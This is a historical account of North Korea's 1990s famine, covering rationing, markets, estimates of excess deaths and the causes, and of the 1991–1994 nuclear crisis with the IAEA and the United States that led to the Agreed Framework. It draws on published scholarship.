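The two provinces needed grain from elsewhere just as Chinese maize stopped arriving, but in 1994 the government suspended rationing in North and South Hamgyong, Ryanggang and Kangwon, and banned food shipments into all four. It also took back 5 kilograms of grain from each farmer's annual allotment. Refugees from the Hamgyong provinces said they received about 60 percent of their rations that year, with temporary stoppages, so the suspension was probably not complete. Lee dates the famine from 1994 because the official death rate, which had been falling, rose from 5.5 per thousand in 1993 to 6.8.

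Pyongyang, where the ruling elite lived, stayed much better supplied. Weathersby writes that the government directed scarce food to people it considered politically reliable. Haggard and Noland found no evidence that the government set out to starve any particular group, as Stalin had done in Ukraine. But it did decide which provinces would go without, and it chose those already shortest of food.

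Interviews with 381 North Korean migrants in China in 1999 show how completely rationing then failed. Robinson, Lee and colleagues, in *Famine, Mortality, and Migration*, asked them about their households' main source of food, with these results for the most common answers:

| Main source of food | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rations | 50.7% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Foraging | 14.4% | 29.7% | 43.6% |
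| Barter | 12.1% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Own crops | 9.2% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Buying | 11.5% | 16.3% | 11.3% |

Nearly three-quarters of these migrants came from North Hamgyong, so the table reflects conditions in the worst-hit part of the country. Foraging meant gathering leaves, grasses and bark, which people ground up and mixed with a little grain. Of the 167 households that mainly foraged in 1998, 88 had lost at least one member since the start of 1995.

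Most modern famines have killed mainly rural people, but about 60 percent of North Koreans lived in towns, and farmers had first access to the crop. One man told the interviewers that in most big cities "there is no place to forage or to grow anything". The survey found no significant difference in deaths between urban and other households, although this may reflect which families sent someone to China.

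### What the floods added

In July and August 1995 floods struck much of the country. The government said they had destroyed nearly two million tons of grain and displaced 5.4 million people. Lee quotes another official figure for the lost grain, 1.2 million tons. The government had made the damage worse by clearing hillsides to plant more grain. Without trees, the soil washed into the rivers and raised their beds.

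In January 1996 the government announced that it would issue no rations until May and would immediately execute anyone caught stealing food or animals. More floods followed that summer, and a drought in 1997. By Kong's figures, the total grain supply, including foreign aid, fell below 4 million tons in both years.

The floods worsened the famine but did not start it. North Korea had asked South Korea and Japan for food in May 1995, two months before the heavy rain. In June, South Korea agreed to give 150,000 tons and Japan agreed to supply 300,000, half of it free.

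The floods made it easier for the government to ask for more aid, because it could blame the weather. It named the office in charge of foreign relief the Flood Damage Rehabilitation Committee. Some relief agencies also found this explanation convenient, since it let them help without criticising the economic system.

### The growth of markets

As rations disappeared, people began to buy and sell food illegally. As concessions, the government raised the limit on private garden plots from 80 to 120 square metres and temporarily allowed farmers' markets to sell grain. Early in 1995 it let local authorities and state firms import and trade food on their own account.

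Households went much further than these rules allowed. Factory workers left their jobs to look for food, and many people crossed the Chinese border illegally with anything they could exchange for grain. By 1997 a third of the migrant households that Robinson and colleagues studied got most of their food by barter or purchase.

In December 1996 Kim Jong Il complained that people travelling in search of food were causing disorder and ordered officials to stop them. The officials had little success. Weathersby explains that the people who would have had to close the markets relied on them to survive.

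Some foreign aid also ended up in the markets. Haggard and Noland estimate that 30 percent or more of the aid went to soldiers, officials, traders and others whom donors had not meant it for. Farmers, too, could earn more by selling grain privately than by handing it over to the state. Diverting aid deprived hungry people of free food, but it also increased the amount of food for sale and may have lowered its price. Those who had foreign currency or something to trade benefited most.

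Markets weakened one of the government's main means of control, because people who bought their own food no longer depended on a workplace and a ration card. Kong cites an estimate that by 2000 the informal economy was larger than the official one.

### Counting the dead

Nobody could carry out a random survey of deaths inside North Korea during the famine, so researchers have had to work from refugees' accounts, comparisons with other countries or the government's own population figures. They use these to estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected if earlier death rates had continued.

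*Mortality in North Korean migrant households* (Robinson, Lee and colleagues, The Lancet, 1999) was the first careful attempt to estimate famine deaths from refugees' accounts. In the summer of 1998, interviewers asked North Koreans in north-eastern China about births and deaths in their families. The death rate in these families for 1995–97 came to 42.8 per thousand a year, about eight times the normal level. If the same rate had applied to the whole country, there would have been about 2.4 million excess deaths in those three years.

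There are good reasons not to extend the rate this way. Robinson and colleagues themselves warn that a survey of migrants cannot replace a national sample. Lee notes that about 90 percent of the respondents came from the two Hamgyong provinces, which had the country's highest death rates even before the famine. People whose relatives had died may also have been more likely to leave.

In their 1999 survey, Robinson and colleagues tried to check this last point by asking migrants about siblings whose households had sent nobody to China. The death rate in those households, based on answers from 142 migrants, was even higher, at 59.1 per thousand a year. This suggests that migration alone did not inflate the results, although siblings of migrants are not an independent sample and often lived in the same hard-hit region.

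Claims of three million deaths or more have weaker support. One came from a South Korean charity, the Korean Buddhist Sharing Movement, which also relied on refugees and counted all deaths rather than excess deaths. The American scholar Nicholas Eberstadt noticed that North Korea elected the same number of parliamentary delegates in 1998 as in 1990. Since each delegate was supposed to represent 30,000 people, he concluded that three million people were missing. But the government had dropped that rule before the 1998 election.

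Goodkind and West (2001), in *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact*, added the rise in China's death rates during its famine of 1958–61 to North Korea's rate for 1994, which gave just over a million excess deaths. They then used a 1998 survey of malnourished children in North Korea to estimate infant mortality at 87 deaths per thousand births, well below the 136 implied by the Chinese comparison. Scaling the total down to match gave about 600,000 excess deaths.

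Lee objects that the two famines were too different for this comparison. China's famine followed good harvests and a sudden upheaval in farming, lasted about three years and killed mainly villagers. North Korea's came after years of shortage, lasted longer and severely affected the towns. The objection applies more strongly to the upper figure, since the lower one at least uses a measurement from North Korea.

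Lee projected the 1993 population forward at normal birth and death rates and compared the result with the official population for 2000. The difference was between 580,000 and 690,000. This population loss includes births that never happened as well as deaths. When he instead estimated death rates from child malnutrition, the upper end rose to 1.1 million.

After North Korea held a second census in 2008, researchers could see how many people of each age in 1993 were still alive fifteen years later. They first had to correct the 1993 age tables, which left out 691,027 people, most of them probably soldiers. Without the correction, some groups of young men appear to have grown in number as they aged.

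The two censuses show roughly how many people died between 1993 and 2008, but not in which years, so each study has to assume how fast life expectancy fell and recovered. Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012), in *Demographic Changes in North Korea (1993-2008)*, assumed it had returned to its 1993 level by 2000, which implies a short famine and a low death toll. Jeon, Kim and Park (2015), in *A Study on the Population Structure of Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, object that life expectancy would then have had to fall by three years between 2000 and 2008, when there was no new disaster and children's nutrition was improving.

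Jeon and colleagues assumed a slower recovery. They worked forwards from the 1993 census and backwards from the 2008 one, and adjusted the death rates until the two calculations gave the same population for 1998. Kim, in *The Demographic Impacts of Prolonged Famine in North Korea*, a 2011 paper from South Korea's statistics office, also assumed a slow recovery and found excess deaths continuing until 2005. Goodkind and others revised the 2001 estimate in 2011, treating the second census as the more complete of the two. The results compare as follows:

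| Study | Evidence | Excess deaths | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodkind and West | China's famine and child malnutrition | 600,000–1 million | 1995–2000 |
| Goodkind's 2011 revision, as Jeon and colleagues report it | Both censuses | 500,000–600,000 | 1990s famine |
| Kim | Both censuses, slow recovery | 482,000 | 1994–2005 |
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek | Both censuses, recovery by 2000 | 240,000–420,000 | 1990s famine |
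| Jeon and colleagues | Both censuses, slow recovery | 490,000–574,000 | 1995–2000 |

The disagreement is partly about when the famine ended. Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek attribute between 600,000 and 850,000 excess deaths to the wider economic decline from 1993 to 2008, so their low famine figure leaves out many deaths that other researchers would connect with the same collapse.

The best-supported estimate is about half a million excess deaths. The higher range of 600,000 to 1 million, which Haggard and Noland and many others use, predates the second census, in 2008. But all the census studies rely on North Korean counts, and the true figure would be higher if the government inflated the 2008 population to hide its losses.

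### What caused it

North Korea's government blamed the famine on the weather and, less directly, on the loss of its trading partners. The weather cannot have been the main cause, since rationing had broken down in four provinces and death rates had begun to rise a year before the floods. Noland and two colleagues simulated the economy and found that restoring the flooded land and equipment would have added little to the food supply. Bad weather still mattered in particular places and years, such as the north-east in the cold summer of 1993.

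The loss of subsidised trade fits the timing much better. In a statistical study cited by Haggard and Noland, the economists Heather Smith and Yiping Huang concluded that the sudden loss of farm supplies from the socialist countries was the main trigger and climate at most a secondary cause.

But other countries lost Soviet subsidies too. Vietnam suffered a similar shock, yet its exports nearly tripled between 1990 and 1995, after it had reformed its economy and courted foreign investors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to North Korea, because Vietnam was mainly rural, with a long growing season, and giving its farmers more freedom could raise output quickly. North Korea had to feed a large urban population from much poorer land. Even so, Vietnam's experience shows that losing Soviet trade did not have to end in famine.

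The policy of self-reliance helps to explain why the end of subsidised trade led to famine in North Korea. It had committed the country to growing its own grain on unsuitable land with imported oil, and had left it without the exports or credit to buy food when the oil ran out. It also made officials reluctant to change course. As late as 1998, North Korean delegates walked out of a UN meeting on agricultural recovery when a foreign participant used the word "reform".

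The government was also slow to ask for help. In 1991 it invited a mission from the UN's World Food Programme (WFP), but showed the visitors no sign that anything was wrong. In January 1994 an official spokesman called reports of hunger a "wicked deception". Later that year, after the first round of talks that followed the nuclear crisis, North Korean negotiators in Geneva asked the Americans for 2.5 million tons of food. The Americans do not seem to have grasped how large a shortage this implied.

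Foreign governments bear some responsibility for the famine. Sanctions tightened during the nuclear crisis, and in the late 1990s the United States and Japan blocked North Korea's efforts to join international lending institutions. Foreign experts also misjudged the danger. Flake reported in August 1995 that few people outside politics believed that North Koreans were starving. This mistake was easier to make because the North Korean government had hidden the evidence for years and most foreigners saw only Pyongyang.

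Haggard and Noland's more serious charge is that the government cut its own food purchases as foreign donations rose and spent the savings on other priorities. Their import table partly supports this. North Korea imported 1.09 million tons of grain in 1993, before the relief effort, and 1.05 million in 1996, including aid. The donations therefore did little more than restore imports to their earlier level, even though the harvest was much smaller.

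The same table shows that imports had more than halved in 1994, before the relief effort, so lack of money must explain part of the fall in purchases. Weathersby goes further than Haggard and Noland, saying the savings went into nuclear weapons. That is possible, but North Korea did not publish reliable accounts, so the size and use of the savings remain uncertain.

The government's use of aid to replace food purchases probably made the worst years deadlier, but it cannot have started the famine, because large aid shipments began only in 1996. Most likely, the loss of Soviet and then Chinese supplies started the crisis in an economy that self-reliance had left unable to adjust, and weather and the government's own decisions then turned a severe shortage into mass death.

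### Food aid and the fear of collapse

Between 1995 and 1998 foreign donors sent about 2.2 million tons of grain, roughly 14 percent of what North Koreans ate. Kong gives each donor's share of food aid for 1995–2000:

| Donor | Share of food aid |
|---|---|
| United States | 27.9% |
| China | 17.7% |
| Japan | 13.7% |
| South Korea | 12.6% |
| European Union | 8.9% |
| Others | 19.2% |

More than half of the aid came from the United States, Japan and South Korea, the three governments that North Korea considered its main enemies. The table understates China's support, because China also let North Korea import more than it could pay for. North Korea's trade deficit with China exceeded $400 million in each year from 1995 to 1997.

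Donors wanted to save lives, but they also feared what would happen if the state collapsed. China expected refugees to cross into its north-eastern provinces, where many ethnic Koreans lived. South Korea had watched West Germany absorb East Germany and would have had to pay for most of Korean unification. Some analysts worried that a desperate government might start a war.

*The North Korean Economy* (Smith, 1997) describes reports from July 1996 that Beijing had agreed to bring back friendship prices until 2000. China would supply 2.5 million tons of coal, 1.3 million tons of crude oil and half a million tons of grain. Half would be free and the rest would cost a third of the world price, for an average of a sixth. South Korean diplomats confirmed the reports to Smith, but China never acknowledged them.

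China's grain deliveries to North Korea rose from 153,000 tons in 1995 to 547,000 in 1996 and 867,000 in 1997, but North Korea's crude oil imports kept falling. China seems to have given little more than was needed to prevent a collapse. Kong points out that this aid was modest compared with what China had sent after the Korean War.

The fear of collapse gave North Korea some leverage. Kim Jong Il gained aid because nearly every neighbour would suffer if his government fell, and the famine made that danger plain without his having to threaten anyone. His father, Kim Il Sung, had instead gained aid in the 1960s because the Soviet Union and China each risked losing him to the other.

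Haggard and Noland found that governments occasionally withheld food aid for political reasons, Japan most clearly, but more often maintained or increased it to draw North Korea into talks. Official US policy was to keep humanitarian aid separate from politics, but in their view the United States failed to do so in practice. North Korea could therefore expect some aid for attending talks, regardless of what it conceded there.

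The donors' concern for hungry people limited their bargaining power, because stopping food aid would hurt people who had no influence over the government. North Korean officials used this to restrict the relief effort. They limited the number of Korean-speaking aid workers, insisted on handling distribution themselves and closed whole regions to foreigners, including North Hamgyong for a time. Some organisations left in protest, but most large donors stayed.

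This leverage brought in food and some fuel, but it could not restore the old subsidies. Donors paid to keep North Korea from collapsing, and few wanted to make it prosperous. The fear of collapse also faded somewhat as the government survived successive bad years. Smith had predicted in 1997 that foreign help could keep the country at subsistence level for at least five years, and warned against assuming that hunger would bring down the state.

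North Korea regained a little of its former freedom to choose between donors. The World Food Programme (WFP) asked to see where its food went, while China, and later South Korea, gave large amounts with few effective conditions. Haggard and Noland argue that this undercut the WFP, because Pyongyang could refuse inspections and still receive food.

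## The first nuclear crisis, 1991–1994

By the autumn of 1991 Kim Il Sung could get little more from Moscow or Beijing, and neither could give him what he now wanted most, an American promise not to attack him. His nuclear programme was the one thing he had that the Americans badly wanted to stop. Radchenko describes compliance with the inspectors' demands as the only variable Kim controlled, and thinks he meant to trade it for as much as he could get. The bargaining took nearly three years and brought Korea close to war.

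### The thaw

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons worldwide. His main concern was the Soviet arsenal, which the failed coup had made less secure, but the order also covered the weapons in South Korea. According to Oberdorfer, Bush secretly added the bombs kept there for aircraft. In the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Chairman of the International Affairs Committee* (1991), dated 9 October, North Korea's ambassador in Moscow says that his government will watch closely how Bush carries out the withdrawal. He repeats the demand for inspections in the South.

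In December the two Koreas signed their non-aggression agreement. President Roh Tae-woo then declared that there were no nuclear weapons in South Korea, and on December 31 the two governments agreed on their declaration to keep the peninsula free of them. Both promised not to have reprocessing or uranium enrichment plants. This went further than the NPT, which allows such plants under inspection.

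Washington had pressed both Koreas to accept the ban, according to *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (Brookings, 2004), the opening chapter of a history by Joel Wit, Daniel Poneman and Robert Gallucci, three American officials who worked on the crisis. In July 1991, Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew had argued that if the United States rewarded North Korea for doing what the NPT already required, there would be no end to such rewards. A ban on reprocessing was a new obligation, so it could justify something in return.

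North Korea got little in return. On 7 January 1992 Seoul announced that it and Washington would cancel that year's Team Spirit exercise. The annual exercise often involved hundreds of thousands of troops, and North Korea regarded it as a rehearsal for invasion. Washington also granted one high-level meeting, in New York later that month, between Under Secretary of State Arnold Kanter and Kim Yong Sun, the North Korean party's secretary for international affairs. American agencies could not agree on what to offer, so Kanter spoke vaguely of more communication and commerce. He was under orders not to mention normal diplomatic relations. Kim surprised the Americans by saying their troops could stay in Korea even after unification. He asked for more meetings, but the Americans did not agree to any.

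North Korea signed its safeguards agreement on 30 January, and it came into force on 10 April.

### Ninety grams of plutonium

On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA a 150-page inventory of its nuclear material and equipment. Sigal notes in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (1997) that the inventory was more detailed and submitted earlier than the agreement required. North Korea disclosed that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in 1990. That was about a ninetieth of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity, but American intelligence had not known of any reprocessing.

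The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, visited that month and toured the reprocessing plant, which the North Koreans called a radiochemical laboratory. It was six storeys high and about as long as two football fields. His hosts said their scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium in an experiment in 1975–77 and had then gone straight to building this plant, without a pilot plant.

North Korean officials also told Blix's party that they would give up reprocessing in exchange for help getting light-water reactors and fuel. They repeated the proposal to American diplomats in Beijing on 1 June. Sigal writes that the Bush administration dismissed it without discussion between agencies and never replied.

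IAEA inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and its waste. They also wiped surfaces inside the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle radioactive material. Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes whose proportions depend on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should match, but these did not. Blix told the UN Security Council, in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), that they were like two gloves from different pairs. The mismatch suggested that there was other plutonium and waste that North Korea had not declared.

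Samples can also show when plutonium was separated. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, so roughly 5 percent of it decays in the first year. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero, so all the material from a single operation should be the same age. North Korea had declared one operation, in 1990, but the agency's analysis pointed to three, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

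The results were strong evidence that the declaration was false, but they could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, so they were weak evidence that North Korea had enough for a bomb. Sigal adds that other work in the glove boxes might have affected the readings, though this would not easily explain why the stored waste did not match. American intelligence now thought North Korea might have removed enough fuel from the reactor for one or two bombs.

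The missing waste was the best clue to how much plutonium North Korea had separated. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Six kilograms would therefore leave some 1,200, which is much harder to hide. American satellites had photographed two likely waste stores at Yongbyon. One was a building. When two IAEA officials visited it in September 1992, banked earth now hid its lower storey, and their hosts told them it had only one floor. Workers had covered the other site with soil and planted trees and shrubs on it.

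North Korea said both sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which allows the IAEA to go beyond the places a state has declared. The agency had carried out only two before, in Romania and Sweden, and had never demanded one at an undeclared site. It was still embarrassed at having missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and Blix did not want to repeat the mistake.

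On 22 February he showed the satellite photographs to the agency's 35-member board. Three days later the board called on North Korea to open the two sites within a month. China agreed only after two concessions: the deadline would let Pyongyang comply after the next Team Spirit exercise had ended, and the board would ask for "access" to the sites rather than a special inspection.

Mohamed ElBaradei, who later succeeded Blix, had doubts about the request. In a memoir quoted in Sigal's chronology, he writes that the agency was fairly certain North Korea would refuse and could have foreseen that the Security Council would not act strongly. He thinks further negotiation might have achieved more.

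### Notice to leave the treaty, March 1993

By the end of 1992, North Korea's other diplomatic efforts had come to a halt. Its talks with Japan broke down in November. Its talks with South Korea on mutual inspections also stalled, while Washington urged Seoul to ask for very intrusive inspections. A senior American official told Sigal that the South might have had to reconsider if the North had accepted them.

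In October, the United States and South Korea had said they were preparing to hold Team Spirit again in 1993. Donald Gregg, the American ambassador in Seoul, called this one of the biggest mistakes of U.S. policy on Korea. North Korea asked twice that autumn for another meeting like Kanter's, and Washington told it to satisfy the inspectors first.

On 8 March 1993, as the exercise began, Kim Jong Il, now supreme commander of the armed forces, ordered the country into a state of "semi-war". In Washington the same day, a South Korean envoy, Gong Ro Myung, suggested that the Americans hold another high-level meeting with North Korea, partly to keep it from leaving the NPT. Most officials listened politely and said they were reviewing their policy, but one objected that a meeting would send the wrong signal. On his way home, Gong learned that North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the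 treaty.

The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. No country had ever used this clause. The notice of 12 March changed nothing at Yongbyon by itself, but if it took effect on 12 June, the safeguards agreement would lapse and inspectors would have no right to be there. The North Korean government left open a return to the treaty, saying in a statement reprinted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) that its position would not change "until the United States stops its nuclear threats" and the agency became impartial again.

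The notice brought North Korea few penalties. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The vote was 28 to 2, with China and Libya against and four abstentions. To avoid a Chinese veto, the Council began with a mild statement urging further consultation. In May it passed a resolution, with China abstaining, but imposed no sanctions. Russia's suspension of nuclear cooperation did not harm the plutonium programme.

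On 22 April Washington agreed to reopen high-level talks. It had refused six weeks earlier, when a friendly government suggested it and North Korea had made no threats. Sigal explains that the Americans wanted China's support for sanctions and had to show Beijing that they had tried diplomacy first. China's reluctance therefore helped Pyongyang get the talks it had sought since the New York meeting.

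### The joint statement, June 1993

Gallucci, then an assistant secretary of state, met North Korea's first vice foreign minister, Kang Sok Ju, in New York in early June. A few days earlier, North Korea had tested a new missile, the Nodong, which flew about 300 miles. On 11 June, the day before its withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary".

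In return, North Korea got a joint statement of principles that contained "assurances against the threat and use of force, including nuclear weapons". Both governments also promised to respect each other's sovereignty and not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. The statement didn't bind the United States to anything specific, but North Korea had wanted such a promise from Washington for years. It had given up very little in exchange, since it could revive its notice of withdrawal at any time.

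North Korea then claimed that suspending its withdrawal gave it a "unique status", partly inside the treaty and partly outside it. It would let inspectors check that it was not currently diverting nuclear material, but anything more would depend on progress with Washington. The IAEA rejected this position because it considered North Korea still a party to the treaty, with its safeguards agreement fully in force.

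In July 1993, the United States combined inducement with threat. At the second round of talks, it said it was prepared to support the introduction of light-water reactors as part of a final settlement. That month, President Bill Clinton told NBC that if North Korea ever used nuclear weapons, "it would mean the end of their country as they know it".

### Rationing the inspections

For the next eight months North Korea used access to Yongbyon as leverage. It let inspectors service their cameras and seals but do little else. When they tried to do more in August 1993, North Koreans roughed them up, according to Sigal. In September the cameras ran out of film. A US Defense Department official, who called the episode "a game of chicken," told Sigal that the inspectors were partly responsible because they had run the cameras as fast as possible so that North Korea would have to let them back in.

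Blix said that a country could not choose which safeguards to accept. In December he told his board that safeguards no longer gave any meaningful assurance that North Korea's declared installations were peaceful. The Clinton administration was becoming more flexible and now cared more about preventing future plutonium production than about measuring past production. Gallucci told Sigal it was "nuts" to settle whether North Korea had separated eight kilograms of plutonium, two or none, and then let it accumulate hundreds.

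On 29 December American and North Korean negotiators agreed by telephone on four steps for 1 March 1994. The inspectors would begin a new inspection, South Korea would suspend Team Spirit, the two Koreas would resume talks about exchanging envoys, and the United States and North Korea would announce a third round of their own talks.

The bargain collapsed within two weeks. South Korea insisted on exchanging envoys before it suspended Team Spirit, and Washington backed Seoul, although the text required only talks about the exchange. North Korea then stopped the inspectors from taking samples at the reprocessing plant. Sigal blames mainly Seoul and Washington, and the text supports him on the envoys. But sampling was on a list of inspection activities that North Korea had accepted on 15 February, so it also broke its word.

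The IAEA withdrew its team on 15 March, and the next day the Americans cancelled the talks. North Korea had kept its past production hidden but lost the talks it wanted and the promised suspension of Team Spirit. Clinton now approved the Patriot anti-missile batteries for South Korea that its government had put off in February. On 19 March a North Korean negotiator told his South Korean counterpart at Panmunjom, on the border, that Seoul would become a "sea of fire" if war broke out.

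### The fuel rods, spring 1994

On 19 April North Korea notified the IAEA that it would soon refuel the 5-megawatt reactor, which meant removing about 8,000 fuel rods. The Brookings history estimates that a full load contained about 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about five warheads.

The rods were also evidence of the reactor's history. The longer a rod stays in a reactor, the more of its uranium is used up, at a rate that depends on its position. Inspectors could measure rods from known positions to tell whether they were the reactor's original fuel, as North Korea said, or whether the operators had secretly replaced it, most likely in 1989. The IAEA had told North Korea in February 1993 that it would need to select, separate and secure certain rods as they came out.

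On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the IAEA that it had already started removing fuel rods from its reactor. The IAEA called this a serious violation and sent a team, which talked with North Korean officials for three days without reaching agreement. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that the opportunity to secure the rods would be "lost within days". On 30 May the Security Council urged North Korea to preserve the evidence.

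According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), the agency proposed three ways to do so and found no technical or safety reason to refuse any of them. North Korea refused all three and suggested its own method, which the agency said could not show whether this was the first load of fuel. In early June Blix reported that the loss was irreversible.

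North Korea had made it much harder to determine how much plutonium it had already produced. It had also moved fuel rods containing enough plutonium for five bombs from a working reactor into a storage pond, one step closer to the reprocessing plant. Yet it let inspectors watch the discharged rods, and the IAEA was reasonably confident that none had been diverted. A government hiding an earlier diversion of plutonium would have behaved this way, but so would one that wanted to keep a bargaining asset without provoking an attack.

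This move had worse consequences for North Korea than the earlier ones. Washington began to gather votes for UN economic sanctions. On 10 June the IAEA's board suspended all non-medical assistance to North Korea, which left the agency three days later and declared that inspectors would have no further work in the country. Leaving the IAEA did not cancel the safeguards agreement, but North Korea was now threatening to remove the last people who could see whether it was reprocessing the rods.

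### "A declaration of war"

North Korea had repeatedly said that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war, and Washington took this seriously enough to prepare for war. According to Sigal, Clinton decided on 16 June to send substantial reinforcements to join the 37,000 American troops in South Korea. He meant this as a precaution, but the North was likely to mobilise in response, and Sigal argues that the two governments could have drifted into a war neither intended.

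The officials Wit, Poneman and Gallucci give a slightly different account in *Seven Lessons for Dealing With Today's North Korea Nuclear Crisis*. They write that a gradual build-up had already begun and that larger deployments were only about to be considered. They confirm that Washington considered a pre-emptive strike on Yongbyon without Seoul's knowledge. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later claimed to have stopped Clinton from starting a second Korean war. The three officials reply that there were no last-minute telephone calls, that Kim firmly supported sanctions, and that Washington would never have attacked without consulting him.

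The best-known casualty estimates come from Oberdorfer's book *The Two Koreas*. He reports that military leaders told Clinton on 19 May 1994 that they expected a war to kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first 90 days, and to cost more than $61 billion. Oberdorfer also reports that General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea, estimated up to a million dead, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans. The two estimates are hard to compare because the first covers only soldiers, includes the wounded and stops after three months. Clinton's advisers had to weigh these forecasts against the danger of letting North Korea reprocess the rods.

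Sanctions would have had little effect without China, by then North Korea's main supplier of oil and food. Early in 1994 China refused a request from the United States, Britain, France and Russia to join them in threatening sanctions. After North Korea unloaded the reactor, China tried to mediate. Wit and colleagues write that it then appeared to signal to North Korea that it might not block sanctions. They think this alarmed the North Koreans, who already had reason to fear abandonment after China recognized South Korea. The Security Council never voted on sanctions, so it is not known whether China would have blocked them.

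### Carter in Pyongyang

Former president Jimmy Carter telephoned Vice President Al Gore to propose a trip to North Korea, and Clinton approved it as a private visit. On 16 June Carter met Kim Il Sung, who agreed to freeze the nuclear programme and let the inspectors stay while a third round of talks took place. Carter announced this on CNN before Washington had accepted it, and added that he had never agreed with sanctions.

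White House officials were furious, but they used the opening, adding a condition that North Korea not refuel the reactor. The two governments exchanged letters confirming the terms, and the drive for sanctions stopped. Clinton later made light of the quarrel with Carter in an interview with the historian Taylor Branch, quoted in Sigal's chronology.

Critics in Washington thought Kim had escaped too easily. On 21 June Senator D'Amato (1994) entered a series of Washington Post articles into the Congressional Record as proof that the administration was not committed to any principle. In *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Fisher (1994) objected to Carter's claim that the crisis was over, since the weapons programme still existed.

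During the summer, North Korea limited the inspectors mostly to maintaining seals and cameras, and kept them away from a second processing line at the reprocessing plant. Inspectors had found that line in March, at an advanced stage of construction. But the reactor was empty, and inspectors were watching the used fuel. Kim had avoided sanctions and gained a new round of talks in return for a freeze that he could reverse.

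### Threats without a tested bomb

In September 1990 North Korea threatened to leave the NPT if the Soviet Union recognised South Korea. The Soviet Union was by then trying to get rid of an expensive client, and the threat only made it recognise South Korea sooner. Much the same threat worked far better on the United States, which had troops in South Korea and regarded itself as the NPT's chief defender.

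The United States also faced a deadline. In the spring of 1995, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were to decide whether to extend it indefinitely. Wit and colleagues write that a failure to contain North Korea would have badly damaged the treaty just as they met. North Korea's March 1993 notice of withdrawal added an earlier deadline. The Americans had until 12 June to choose between talking and letting the inspectors' legal rights expire. Without the notice, the dispute over the waste sites could have dragged on for years, as the dispute over the safeguards agreement had.

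The fuel rods put even more pressure on Washington because once the operators had mixed them, no later agreement could restore the evidence in them. The rods also contained plutonium, which North Korea could have begun to separate after some weeks of cooling. Within months, it could have had enough for several bombs. According to the United Nations, a 50-megawatt reactor due for completion in 1995 was expected to produce another 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year.

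The United States could have destroyed the reactor and the reprocessing plant from the air. But Seoul lies about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of some of North Korea's long-range guns and rocket launchers, so North Korea could threaten enormous damage without a nuclear weapon. This threat made an attack on Yongbyon look too dangerous and protected the nuclear programme while it was still vulnerable.

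Compellence also requires that the other side can avoid the harm by giving in. North Korea usually left that possibility open. It suspended its withdrawal from the treaty a day before the deadline, stored the rods without reprocessing them, and threatened to expel the inspectors but let them stay. It made an exception when it destroyed the evidence in the rods, and that step brought it closest to war with the United States.

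### What ended the crisis

Sigal argues that the United States spent nearly three years trying to coerce North Korea without success before it succeeded through cooperation. He calls the first approach "crime and punishment" because it treated North Korea as an offender to be prosecuted, with the IAEA providing the main evidence. When Bush removed American nuclear weapons and cancelled Team Spirit, North Korea signed the agreements it had been avoiding. Sigal also says that North Korea stopped reprocessing in 1991 and left the fuel in the reactor for more than a year after the IAEA expected it to be unloaded. He thinks a government trying to get a bomb as fast as possible would not have waited.

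The inspections partly support this. Cameras and seals had failed for long periods between February 1993 and March 1994, so North Korea could have reprocessed fuel unseen. When the IAEA took samples and radiation measurements in March and May 1994, it found no sign that the plant had processed recently irradiated fuel. But North Korea was building the second processing line in the same period, so it was also preparing in case talks failed.

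Wit and colleagues think pressure was essential. They argue that the military build-up, the push for sanctions and China's signals made the North Koreans ready to back down, and that Carter gave them a way to do so without losing face. They note that North Korea did not expel the inspectors in June, perhaps partly because it knew that doing so could bring an American attack.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Wit and his co-authors infer Kim's thinking from the timing, and they are defending a policy they helped carry out. The threat of sanctions was also clear in May, and North Korea unloaded the reactor anyway.

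In May 1992, two years before the sanctions drive, North Korea offered to give up reprocessing in exchange for light-water reactors, so pressure did not create its interest in a deal. Pressure may have persuaded Kim to accept a freeze in June 1994 before he had received anything in return. No one can test this, because Carter's visit stopped the sanctions before Kim could respond to them.

Sigal's account of cooperation is also incomplete. He shows that the United States got results when it offered something, but it usually made its offers after North Korea had made a threat. It refused talks in the autumn of 1992 and agreed to them after North Korea's withdrawal notice. It ignored North Korea's first, polite proposal for light-water reactors. It accepted a similar exchange in the Agreed Framework in October 1994, after North Korea had removed the fuel rods from its reactor and there had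 been a threat of war.

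## The Agreed Framework and its collapse, 1994–2003

Robert Gallucci and Kang Sok Ju signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994, three months after Kim Il Sung's death. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme at once and dismantle it later. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for two light-water reactors, to arrange for oil until the first was running, and to move gradually towards normal relations. The freeze lasted eight years. By January 2003 both governments had abandoned the deal and North Korea had left the NPT.

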